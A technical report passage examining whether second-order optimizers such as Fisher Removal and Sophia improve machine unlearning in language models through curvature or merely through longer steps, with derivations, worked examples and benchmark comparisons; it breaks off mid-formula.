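# Second-order optimizers for making language models forget: curvature or step size?

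## Forgetting losses and the part the optimizer plays

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. For large language models, the unwanted material may be private data, copyrighted text, or technical knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model without that material would remove its influence, but is far too expensive to repeat for every request. The usual substitute is to fine-tune the model briefly on a loss that penalizes it for producing the unwanted material.

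Fine-tuning needs an optimizer, the rule that turns the gradient of the loss (its vector of slopes) into a change in the model's weights. Most unlearning work uses first-order optimizers, which use only the gradient. A smaller group of papers uses second-order optimizers, which also use an estimate of the loss's curvature, and several report more forgetting with less damage to everything else. It is less clear whether the curvature causes the improvement, because second-order optimizers also take steps of a different size, and a first-order optimizer could take steps of that size too.

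### The losses

Unlearning by fine-tuning starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds the examples whose influence or content the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples on which its behaviour should stay as it was. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, write the general problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell_f$ is a forgetting loss on the forget set $D_f$, $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set $D_r$, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the retain set counts. Methods differ mainly in $\ell_f$.

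Gradient ascent (GA) is the crudest choice. It takes the ordinary training loss on the forget set and flips its sign. If $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, then

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right],$$

and minimizing this pushes the probability of each forget answer towards zero. Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds the retain set back in:

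$$L_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, used both as baselines, GradDiff with $\lambda = 1$.

The trouble with GA is that it minimizes a log-probability, which has no lower bound. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general usefulness drops to zero within a short run and its answers turn to gibberish. The paper explains this with a small softmax classifier. Once the classifier has stopped predicting an example's correct label, the GA gradient on that example stays roughly constant in size, so the weights travel a distance proportional to the number of steps.

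Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues propose instead, treats each forget example as a rejected answer and compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Write $\rho = \pi_\theta(y|x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the answer's probability now, relative to its probability at the start. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log(1 + \rho^\beta)\right].$$

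This loss has a floor for any $\beta > 0$. Its gradient on one example is GA's gradient multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\rho^\beta}{1 + \rho^\beta}.$$

At the start the two models agree, so $W = 1$ and NPO takes the same step as GA. As the probability of the forget answer falls, $W$ falls towards zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fixed in *MUSE*, $W$ falls slowly. An answer that has become a hundred times less likely still has weight 0.77, and one that has become ten billion times less likely has weight 0.18. Ratios as extreme as the second are not unusual, because the probability of a long answer is a product over all its tokens. For logistic regression with nearly orthogonal examples, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance travelled grows logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO and linearly under GA.

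Negative preference optimization (NPO), the best-known fix for gradient ascent (GA), works largely by shortening steps. For a single example, it changes the length of GA's gradient but not its direction. Across a batch, it also shifts some weight towards examples the model has not yet forgotten. NPO does not use a curvature matrix.

### The optimizers

A loss fixes what counts as progress. It does not fix how the weights move, and one can hand the same GradDiff or NPO loss to quite different update rules. With $g_t$ for the gradient of the whole loss at step $t$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate, three of them are

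$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SGD:}\quad & \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t \\
\text{AdamW:}\quad & \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon} + \kappa\,\theta_t\right) \\
\text{Newton:}\quad & \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, H_t^{-1} g_t
\end{aligned}$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient unmodified. In AdamW, the standard choice for language models, $m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients and $v_t$ is a running average of their squares. AdamW keeps both averages separately for each weight and corrects them for starting at zero. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\kappa$ pulls all weights slightly towards zero. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian $H_t$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

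While a weight's gradient stays steady, AdamW's ratio $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ is close to plus or minus one, so the weight moves by about $\eta$ whether the gradient is large or tiny. Multiplying the loss by ten therefore leaves the steps unchanged. Zhang and colleagues point out this scale invariance when they vary the weights of their loss terms, noting that the effective learning rate does not change. It also qualifies their theory, which assumes plain gradient descent, while their language-model runs used AdamW. When NPO's weight shrinks the gradient, AdamW divides by the gradient's own recent size and so restores part of the step size. It restores only part because $v_t$ averages over many steps. Forgetting 400 examples in batches of 32 over ten epochs takes about 125 steps, and at the usual decay rate of 0.999 the large early gradients are still in the average at the end.

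The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, which measures how the slope along one weight changes as the other moves. Newton's rule divides slope by curvature, so it takes longer steps where the curvature is low and shorter steps where it is high. On a bowl-shaped quadratic loss, one step with $\eta = 1$ reaches the minimum. For a model with seven billion weights, the matrix would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so every practical method approximates it. Sophia, the optimizer used in *SOUL*, keeps only an estimate of the diagonal, while Kronecker-factored methods also keep interactions between weights in the same layer.

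Another obstacle is that Newton's method moves toward a point where the slope is zero, whether that point is a minimum or a maximum. Switching to gradient ascent (GA) flips the sign of both the gradient and the Hessian, so the signs cancel and the step is the same as the one that would minimize the training loss on the forget set. Near a minimum of that loss, Newton's method would therefore teach the model the text it should forget. A second-order unlearning method has to take its curvature from something other than the raw GA loss, or force that curvature to be positive.

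The Gauss-Newton matrix does the second of these by construction. It combines how the model's outputs (the unnormalized scores for the next token) respond to each weight with how the loss curves as a function of those outputs. The usual language-model loss curves only upwards in the outputs, so the resulting matrix $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, rely on a more intuitive reading. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\,\delta$ approximates the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the model's next-token distributions before and after the change. If one computes $G$ on the retain set and multiplies the forget gradient by its inverse, the step favours weight changes that barely disturb the retained behaviour. This effect on the step's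 direction is the best argument for expecting curvature to help in unlearning.

To compute the Fisher matrix, one draws answers from the model's own predictions, takes the gradient of each answer's log-probability, and averages the outer product of each gradient with itself. For a language model with the usual loss, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. Many implementations replace the sampled answers with those in the training data, which is easier but gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. AdamW's $v_t$ resembles the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, so the division between first-order and second-order optimizers is partly a matter of convention. This report treats AdamW as first-order.

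In practice $G$ is close to singular, so multiplying the gradient by its inverse would move the weights very far along directions that barely affect the outputs. Damping limits this by adding a constant $\mu$ to the diagonal, which makes the step $(G + \mu I)^{-1} g$. When $\mu is large, the curvature has almost no effect and the step is approximately $g/\mu$, a short ordinary gradient step. Changing $\mu$ therefore changes both how much the curvature affects the step and how far the weights move.

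### The one-shot influence update

Curvature entered unlearning through a method that takes only one step. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) treats the removal of a training example as a small reduction of that example's weight in the training loss, and estimates how the trained weights would respond. The argument extends to a whole forget set. Let $L_D$ be the summed loss over all training data and $L_F$ the summed loss over the forget set, and define

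$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; L_D(\theta) - \varepsilon L_F(\theta).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the original model $\theta_o$; at $\varepsilon = 1$ it is the model retrained without the forget set. At every such minimum the gradient vanishes, so $\nabla L_D(\theta(\varepsilon)) = \varepsilon \nabla L_F(\theta(\varepsilon))$. Differentiating both sides at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = \nabla L_F(\theta_o)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $L_D$ at $\theta_o$. If the weights kept moving in that straight line all the way to $\varepsilon = 1$, they would arrive at

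$$\theta_{\text{retrained}} \approx \theta_o + H^{-1} \nabla L_F(\theta_o).$$

The plus sign means that the update climbs the forget loss. (*RelatIF* (2020) states the result for a single example whose weight goes up, hence with a minus sign.)

The influence update approximates a Newton step on the retain loss $L_D - L_F$, starting from $\theta_o$. The original model already minimizes $L_D$, so the gradient of the retain loss at $\theta_o$ is $-\nabla L_F(\theta_o)$, and a Newton step with $\eta = 1$ goes to $\theta_o + (H - H_F)^{-1}\nabla L_F(\theta_o)$, where $H_F$ is the Hessian of $L_F$. Dropping $H_F$, which is small when the forget set is a small share of the data, gives the influence update. Jia and colleagues noticed this match and took it as a reason to repeat the step many times with a second-order optimizer.

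The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that $H$ has an inverse, and that the linear approximation is still accurate at the end of the step. McKinney and colleagues note that the theory holds for linear models with a strictly convex loss but gives no guarantee for neural networks. For studying step size, though, the one-shot update has an advantage over repeated versions because it has no learning rate, and its length is part of the prediction about where the retrained model lies. Once someone repeats the step, the model is no longer at the minimum that the derivation assumed, and a learning rate returns, which makes the length a tuning choice.

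### Direction and length

All of these rules multiply a gradient, or an average of gradients, by some matrix before stepping. (AdamW's pull towards zero is a small extra.) That matrix is the preconditioner $P$: the identity for SGD, a diagonal matrix for AdamW, an inverse Hessian for Newton. Any step $\Delta = -\eta P g$ then splits into two factors,

$$\Delta = \|\Delta\| \cdot \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},$$

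a length and a direction. A change of preconditioner normally alters both.

Suppose a model has two weights, with a gradient of $(1, 1)$ and curvatures of 10 and 0.1. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights by $(-0.1, -0.1)$, a distance of about 0.14. Newton's method with $\eta = 1$ moves them by $(-0.1, -10)$, a distance of about 10. If the Newton run forgets more, the reason may be that the curvature matrix identified the weight that could move a long way without harm. Or it may be that the run went about seventy times as far, and SGD would have done as well at that distance. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a third run that uses SGD's direction and Newton's step length.

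Giving AdamW and Newton's method the same learning rate does not make their step sizes comparable. At $\eta = 10^{-5}$, AdamW moves each weight by roughly $10^{-5}$ per step, whereas Newton's method takes $10^{-5}$ times its proposed step, which can be any length.

Step length matters less in ordinary training, where two sensible optimizers both head for low loss and step length mostly affects how soon they get there. Gradient ascent has no such endpoint, so the distance travelled largely determines how much the model forgets and how much else it loses. When Zhang and colleagues made a model forget 1 percent of the *TOFU* data, gradient ascent reached its best forgetting score at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. On a task like that, doubling an optimizer's step length effectively makes it a different method.

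Even in ordinary training, step length can account for most of the difference between two optimizers. Agarwal, Anil and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates* with a method they named grafting. At each step they gave the same gradient to two optimizers, took the direction of one's step, and rescaled it to the length of the other's. They tried all pairings of SGD, Adam and AdaGrad (an older relative of Adam). On ImageNet image classification, SGD reached 75.4 percent accuracy and AdaGrad 65.3. AdaGrad's directions at SGD's lengths reached 73.7, while SGD's directions at AdaGrad's lengths reached only 65.0. In English-to-French translation, AdaGrad had a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 41.6 against SGD's 39.8, and SGD's directions at AdaGrad's lengths scored 41.4.

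That result alone does not show that the same holds for unlearning. None of the three optimizers uses a real curvature matrix, so their directions were already fairly similar. The main experiments also grafted layer by layer, and using a separate step length for each layer changes the direction of the overall step. In translation experiments, Agarwal and colleagues could not reproduce AdaGrad's performance by correcting only SGD's learning-rate schedule. Still, the result puts the burden of proof on anyone who credits a preconditioner without controlling for step length.

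Shampoo, an optimizer with full matrix preconditioners, shows how hard it can be to separate curvature from step size in working systems. *A Distributed Data-Parallel PyTorch Implementation of the Distributed Shampoo Optimizer* (2023) lists grafting, in which the matrices set the direction of the step and a simpler method sets its length, as a major requirement for making Shampoo work at all. Careful tuning doesn't separate the two either. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) selects the learning rate and preconditioner schedule separately for grafted and ungrafted Shampoo, and acknowledges that this compares two tuned recipes and does not isolate grafting. Tuning is still useful because it rules out the simplest explanation for a difference, a badly set baseline.

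### The benchmarks

Whether a longer step looks like progress also depends on the measuring stick. Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks.

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Maini and colleagues fine-tune a model on all of them and then ask an unlearning method to remove 1, 5 or 10 percent. Since the authors do not exist, a model fine-tuned only on the remaining ones shows what perfect forgetting looks like. The comparison runs through the truth ratio,

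$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|} \text{ over wrong answers } \hat a}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer to question $q$ and the exponents correct for answer length. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. The samples are the truth ratios of the unlearned model and of the retain-only model on the forget set. Higher is better, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: answer probability, word overlap with the correct answer (ROUGE) and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on world facts. A single score near zero drags the whole mean down.

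The p-value falls if the model forgets too little or too much. It also depends on sample size, so the test detects differences less easily on the 40 questions of the 1 percent task than on the 400 of the 10 percent task. The definition is still in use, for instance in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026). Jia and colleagues, however, use "forget quality" to mean one minus the p-value of a test between the forget and retain sets, so their figures are not comparable with the official ones.

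MUSE uses real text, with BBC news articles in one version and the Harry Potter novels in the other. Lee and colleagues score six properties. For forgetting, they measure how closely the model continues passages from the forget set, how well it answers questions about them, and whether an outsider could tell that the passages were in the training data. The metric for the last of these, PrivLeak, is the relative difference between a membership test's success rate on the unlearned model and its success rate on a retrained model. The ideal value is zero, and forgetting too much or too little moves it away from zero in opposite directions. Utility is measured by question-answering on the retain set, and the remaining two properties concern larger forget sets and repeated requests.

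WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) has 3,668 questions, and guessing gives 25 percent accuracy. The paper's stated aim is to lower accuracy on these questions while keeping it on general tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a typical set-up, with technical papers from the hazardous fields as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. The benchmark has no retrained model to match, so forgetting too much is penalized only if it lowers scores on the general tests.

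In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on TOFU, all with AdamW, and gave each 27 tuning trials. GradDiff came last, at 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the overall score combined forgetting, utility and privacy, but first, at 0.87, when privacy was left out. It had forgotten far more than a retrained model would have, which lowered the score with privacy and raised the one without. An optimizer that only lengthened GradDiff's steps could therefore look like an improvement on the score without privacy and a failure on the score with it.

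## Newton-style updates with a recursively built inverse Fisher matrix

The one-shot influence update needs an inverse curvature matrix, which nobody can compute exactly for a language model. In an early attempt to approximate one, Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024, *Second-Order Information Matters*) replaced the Hessian with an empirical Fisher matrix made from retain-set gradients and multiplied the forget set's gradient by its inverse. They reported consistently better unlearning than with first-order methods on models of up to 2.7 billion weights.

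### Building the inverse one gradient at a time

The construction comes from research on pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights it can do without. Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, start from the damped empirical Fisher matrix of $N$ gradients,

$$F_N = \mu I + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top,$$

where $\mu$ is the damping. Inverting such a matrix directly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of weights. However, each gradient adds only the outer product of one vector with itself, and the Woodbury identity (in its simplest form, the Sherman-Morrison formula) turns the inverse before such an addition into the inverse after it:

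$$F_i^{-1} = F_{i-1}^{-1} - \frac{(F_{i-1}^{-1} g_i)(F_{i-1}^{-1} g_i)^\top}{N + g_i^\top F_{i-1}^{-1} g_i}, \qquad F_0^{-1} = \frac{1}{\mu} I.$$

Take two weights, $\mu = 1$, and two gradients, $g_1 = (2, 0)$ and $g_2 = (2, 2)$. The recursion starts at the identity matrix and runs twice:

$$F_0^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad F_1^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac13 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad F_2^{-1} = \frac{1}{11}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2 \\ -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

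The last matrix is the exact inverse of $F_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$. If the forget gradient is $(1, 1)$, multiplying by $F_2^{-1}$ gives $(1, 3)/11$. The second weight moves three times as far as the first because the retain gradients depend less on it. The step is also about a fifth as long as the forget gradient.

If both retain gradients are a hundred times smaller and the damping stays at 1, the result is about $(0.9994, 0.9996)$, which is almost identical to the original gradient.

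The weights stay fixed during the recursion, so a thousand rounds produce one inverse Fisher matrix, not a thousand Newton steps.

Two approximations make the method practical. The first keeps only small square blocks along the diagonal and ignores interactions between weights in different blocks. Gu and colleagues use blocks of 48 weights, which still means storing six billion numbers for a model with 125 million weights. The second uses the empirical Fisher in place of the Hessian. Singh and Alistarh found that, in small image classifiers, the two are closely alike in structure but differ in scale, and they suggest correcting the scale with a tunable constant. This constant doesn't change the ranking of weights to prune, but in unlearning it makes the step length a tuning choice again.

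### Fisher Removal and Fisher Forgetting

Gu and colleagues propose two algorithms. Fisher Removal does the following for each batch of forget examples:

1. Reset the inverse matrix to $\frac{1}{\mu} I$, with $\mu = 1$.
2. Go through 1,024 batches of retain examples, compute each gradient at the current weights, and update the inverse.
3. Compute the gradient $g_f$ of the ordinary training loss on the forget batch.
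4. Change the weights to $\theta + \gamma F^{-1} g_f$, where $\gamma$ is a learning rate.

The recursion runs 1,024 times for every weight update, and there is one weight update per forget batch. One unlearning cycle covers 128 forget examples, so batches of eight, for instance, would mean 16 weight updates, each with a newly built matrix. The longer experiments run two consecutive cycles, for a total of 256 examples. Fisher Removal uses each batch only once within a cycle, so it is a series of small influence updates, each for different examples.

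Fisher Forgetting replaces the last two steps with noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\, F^{-1/4} \odot z.$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian noise and $c$ is a constant, about 0.0056 at the chosen settings. Weights that matter little to the retain set receive more noise. The formula does not include the forget gradient, and the forget batches determine only how many times the loop runs, so the algorithm does not target what it erases.

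### The experiments

Gu and colleagues tested two families of language models, GPT-Neo and OPT, each at 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. The four datasets were ARC-Easy (school science questions), PIQA (physical common sense), MathQA (mathematical word problems) and LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage). They compared their algorithms with retraining for five epochs without the forget examples, one further epoch of fine-tuning on the retain set, and gradient ascent.

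To measure forgetting they used exposure, which ranks a forget example by likelihood among about 1,000 other sequences, here from court documents:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 1000 - \log_2 \text{rank}.$$

The most likely sequence scores about 10 and the least likely about 0. The table lists selected results, each as the change in test accuracy (in percentage points) followed by the change in exposure.

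| Task, model, forget examples | Retraining | Gradient ascent | Fisher Removal | Fisher Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, GPT-Neo 125M, 128 | −0.50 / −0.03 | −3.50 / −3.03 | −0.36 / −1.95 | +0.07 / −0.06 |
| PIQA, GPT-Neo 2.7B, 128 | −0.33 / −0.15 | −0.33 / −0.28 | −1.36 / −0.79 | −0.60 / −0.00 |
| PIQA, OPT 1.3B, 256 | −0.76 / −0.00 | −17.73 / −4.29 | −7.95 / −5.91 | −0.68 / −0.01 |
| MathQA, GPT-Neo 2.7B, 256 | −0.44 / −0.11 | −3.46 / −1.79 | −5.64 / −5.21 | −0.67 / −0.01 |
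| LAMBADA, GPT-Neo 1.3B, 256 | −0.72 / −0.81 | −58.43 / +0.55 | +0.47 / −1.81 | −0.52 / +0.05 |
| LAMBADA, GPT-Neo 2.7B, 256 | +1.32 / −1.24 | −59.60 / −1.76 | −56.79 / −3.01 | −2.37 / −0.06 |

PIQA, MathQA and LAMBADA provide 36 comparisons between Fisher Removal and gradient ascent. In 21 of them, the method that lowered exposure more also lost more accuracy, so the two may have stopped at different points on the same trade-off. Of the other 15, Fisher Removal did better in 14 (one with a tie on accuracy) and gradient ascent in one. Fisher Removal therefore has a real but inconsistent advantage. In the overall ranking of five methods, where 1 is best, Fisher Removal's average rank for preserving accuracy on GPT-Neo was 4.08, against 4.17 for gradient ascent.

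Gu and colleagues also judge success inconsistently. They define ideal unlearning as producing a model that nobody could distinguish from one that never saw the data, but they treat a larger drop in exposure than retraining produces as superior. On PIQA with OPT 1.3B, retraining left exposure unchanged and Fisher Removal lowered it by 5.91, which is a large overshoot by their own definition.

A second study counted memorized passages. The team trained the 125-million-weight models further on medical transcripts or on emails from the energy company Enron, then prompted them with the first ten tokens of 128 training texts. GPT-Neo reproduced 16 of the medical texts before unlearning, 8 after gradient ascent and 4 after Fisher Removal. The counts for the emails were 20, 9 and 5. There are no matching accuracy figures for these results, so it is unclear how much else the models lost.

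### Tuning and step length

Gu and colleagues fixed the learning rate for gradient ascent at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the rate they used for training, without tuning it for these comparisons. For Fisher Removal, they chose $\gamma$ by a grid search between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. Every value on that grid is at least twice the gradient ascent rate, and the selected value, $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$, is five times as large.

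The damping makes this more serious. With $\mu = 1$, the matrix changes a step noticeably only where retain gradients are large. Suppose that the gradient has a length of 10 over all 125 million weights. The squared lengths in the 2.6 million blocks then add up to 100, so at most 100 blocks can have an average squared gradient above 1. In every other block the inverse matrix leaves between half and all of each gradient component, and in a typical block it leaves practically all of it. For most weights, Fisher Removal would then be gradient ascent at five times the learning rate. (The exceptions could still matter, since the largest gradients are there.)

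On LAMBADA with GPT-Neo 1.3B, Fisher Removal did far less damage than gradient ascent, the opposite of what this alone would predict. One possible reason is that the matrix shrinks steps where retain gradients are large. Along a direction where they have typical size $s$, it multiplies the step by $1/(1 + s^2)$, which barely changes the step at $s = 0.01$ but cuts it about a hundredfold at $s = 10$. A model that starts to break down has large retain gradients, so the matrix would shrink the steps just when gradient ascent becomes unstable. Gradient clipping or a shorter run might provide much of the same protection. The other possibility is that gradient ascent may have run through an adaptive optimizer and taken much longer steps than the formula suggests, since a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ is ordinary for Adam but tiny for the plain gradient steps in the published pseudocode.

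Gu and colleagues compared the distribution of last-layer weights in GPT-Neo 125M after unlearning on ARC-Easy with that of the retrained model. The KL divergence was 425 for Fisher Removal and 1,176,792 for gradient ascent. A histogram of weights is a crude measure of distance, but the gap is so large that the two methods probably did not move the model equally far.

Fisher Removal also uses 1,024 retain batches before each step, whereas gradient ascent uses none. GradDiff would have been a fairer comparison because it uses retain data without a curvature matrix, but it is not among the baselines.

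Gu and colleagues came closest to a controlled test when they varied each method's coefficients and plotted trade-off curves for OPT 125M on LAMBADA and PIQA. But their written conclusions from those curves concern differentially private training and don't establish whether Fisher Removal beats a well-tuned gradient ascent. A better test would replace the inverse matrix with the identity and try several values of $\gamma$. It would also take little time, since gradient ascent took 4 seconds on the medical transcripts, while Fisher Removal took 1,570, almost 400 times as long.

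### What another Newton step buys in convex models

Research on certified unlearning has produced theorems on how many Newton steps unlearning needs for simpler models. Certified unlearning adds enough random noise to the updated weights that an observer can barely tell them from retrained weights with the same noise. An update that lands further from the retrained model needs more noise to hide the difference, which makes the final predictions worse.

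Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, study regularized regression models in which the number of weights $p$ grows in proportion to the number of training examples $n$. They start from the trained model and take full Newton steps on the retain loss. After one step, their bound on the distance to the retrained model shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The noise added to hide this distance has $p$ components and changes a prediction by about $\sqrt{p}$ times the distance, so the error does not vanish as $n$ grows, even when only one example is removed. After two steps, the bound shrinks like $1/n$, and the error vanishes.

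For $m$ forgotten examples, a sufficient number of steps $t$ satisfies

$$t > 1 + \log_2\frac{1 + \alpha}{1 - 3\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\log(m+1)}{\log n}.$$

With a million training examples, the formula gives two steps for one forgotten example, three for nine and four for 31. It breaks down near 100 forgotten examples, the cube root of a million, where the starting point may be too far away for Newton's method to converge quickly. These figures are only illustrations, since the theorem describes the limit of large $n$.

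The claim that a single step fails rests on an upper bound that Zou and colleagues did not prove to be tight. Their logistic regression simulations support the claim, with one-step errors falling at about the predicted rate. Two-step errors fell faster than the theorem's bound, roughly as $n^{-1.5}$.

Three of the same researchers then helped remove the need for the second step, which had been compensating for the accuracy lost to Laplace noise. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) keeps nearly the same setting but uses Gaussian noise and a definition of certification that suits it. One Newton step is then enough, provided the number of forgotten examples grows more slowly than about $n^{1/4}$. In simulations, the prediction error after one step fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{p}$ with Gaussian noise and stayed flat with Laplace noise.

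Newton's method on the retain loss recomputes the retain gradient after each step. That gradient approaches zero near the retrained model, so a second step corrects the first and later ones become tiny. Repeating a Fisher Removal step does not have this effect, because it follows the forget gradient. The two gradients are exact opposites at the original minimum, but not once the weights move. At the retrained model the forget gradient is generally not zero, so another step on the same examples goes past the target. Gu and colleagues warn that repeated application may damage the model.

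The theory also allows a direct comparison with first-order steps. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, count the steps each method needs to come within a distance $\tau$ of the retrained model. Let $\nu$ be the strength of the regularizer, and let $a$ be the forget set's share of the data times the original model's prediction error on it, divided by $\nu$. With a strongly convex regularizer, the counts grow at most like

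$$\text{gradient descent: } \frac{L\|A\|^2}{\nu}\log\frac{a}{\tau}, \qquad \text{Newton: } M\sqrt{a} + \log\frac{a}{\tau}.$$

$A$ is the matrix of retained data, $L$ bounds the loss's second derivative, and $M$ measures how far the loss is from quadratic (0 for squared error, 1 for logistic loss). Gradient descent multiplies the logarithm by a factor that can be very large when the data are badly scaled, while Newton's method only adds a term to it, which is small when the forget set is small.

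This is the clearest case for curvature so far, because both methods aim at the same retrained model and the first-order method uses a standard step size for its problem. But the comparison slightly favors Newton's method. The two theorems use different units for distance and regularization, and with an ordinary squared-weight penalty the size of the data can re-enter Newton's step count under the square root. The step counts also leave out that a Newton step takes far more computation than a gradient step. The guarantee also depends on limiting the step length, which Doikov and Koloskova do by adding damping in proportion to the size of the gradient. Their method therefore takes heavily damped steps far from the solution and nearly pure Newton steps close to it, whereas Gu and colleagues kept their damping fixed at 1.

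Like the influence update, all of these results start from a model trained exactly to a minimum. They also assume a loss that is convex in the weights, a strongly convex regularizer, and a model whose predictions depend on a weighted sum of the inputs. Language models violate the convexity assumption because their losses have many minima and directions of negative curvature. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) extends the certified approach to nonconvex losses with additional techniques. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues) instead obtains a guarantee without a Newton step, by fine-tuning on the retain set with added noise.

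## How Sophia's clipped step acts on a forgetting loss

Fisher Removal computes more than a thousand gradients for every step, which makes it hard to use for long runs on large models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed Sophia, an optimizer for pretraining language models that uses curvature with far less computation. Sophia keeps one curvature number per weight and caps how far any weight can move in one step. Jia and colleagues later built their unlearning method, SOUL, on Sophia, but with the constants they chose, the curvature estimate probably affects the steps of very few weights.

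### The update, line by line

At step $t$, Sophia computes the gradient $g_t$ of the loss on one batch and then does the following for each weight separately:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_t &= (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1\, m_{t-1} \\
h_t &= (1-\beta_2)\, \hat h_t + \beta_2\, h_{t-k} \qquad \text{(every } k \text{ steps)} \\
\theta_{t+1} &= \theta_t - \eta\, \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_t}{\max(\gamma h_t, \epsilon)},\, 1\right)
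\end{aligned}$$

The top line is a running average of gradients, much as in AdamW. The middle line is a running average of $\hat h_t$, a noisy estimate of the Hessian's diagonal. Liu and colleagues refresh it every ten steps and keep the old value in between, so the curvature adds less than 5 percent to the running time. (Sophia also pulls all weights slightly towards zero, as AdamW does.)

The last line starts from Newton's rule for a single weight, which divides the slope by the curvature. The maximum prevents division by a negative number or a number close to zero. The clip function then limits the ratio to between −1 and 1, so no weight moves further than $\eta$ in one step.

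Suppose that $\eta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 1$, and that three weights all have an average gradient of 0.2 but curvatures of 2, 0.1 and −3. The weight with curvature 2 has a ratio of 0.1 and moves by 0.0001. The weight with curvature 0.1 has a ratio of 2, which the cap reduces to 1, so it moves by 0.001. The weight with negative curvature has a huge ratio because its gradient is divided by the tiny $\epsilon$. The cap reduces this ratio to 1 as well, so the weight also moves by 0.001. Both capped weights take a sign step, in which the gradient determines only the direction and $\eta$ sets the size.

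Liu and colleagues motivate the cap with a two-weight loss that is steep along one weight and flat along the other. Gradient descent needs a small learning rate for the steep direction, so it moves slowly along the flat one. Sign steps oscillate along the steep direction. Newton's method converges to a saddle point because the loss curves downwards in places. Sophia starts with sign steps in those places, then reaches the minimum in a few steps once it enters the part of the valley where curvature is positive.

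The constant $\gamma$ determines how many weights hit the cap, but not how far those weights move. Liu and colleagues recommend tuning $\gamma$ on a small model until 10 to 50 percent of the weights stay below the cap. At least half of the weights therefore take sign steps even when Sophia is tuned this way.

They offer two ways to compute $\hat h_t$. Hutchinson's estimator draws a random vector $u$ and returns $u \odot (Hu)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Its average is exactly the Hessian's diagonal, including any negative entries. The Gauss-Newton-Bartlett estimator replaces the labels in the batch with labels drawn from the model's own predictions, computes the batch gradient $\hat g$ on them, and returns

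$$\hat h = B\, \hat g \odot \hat g,$$

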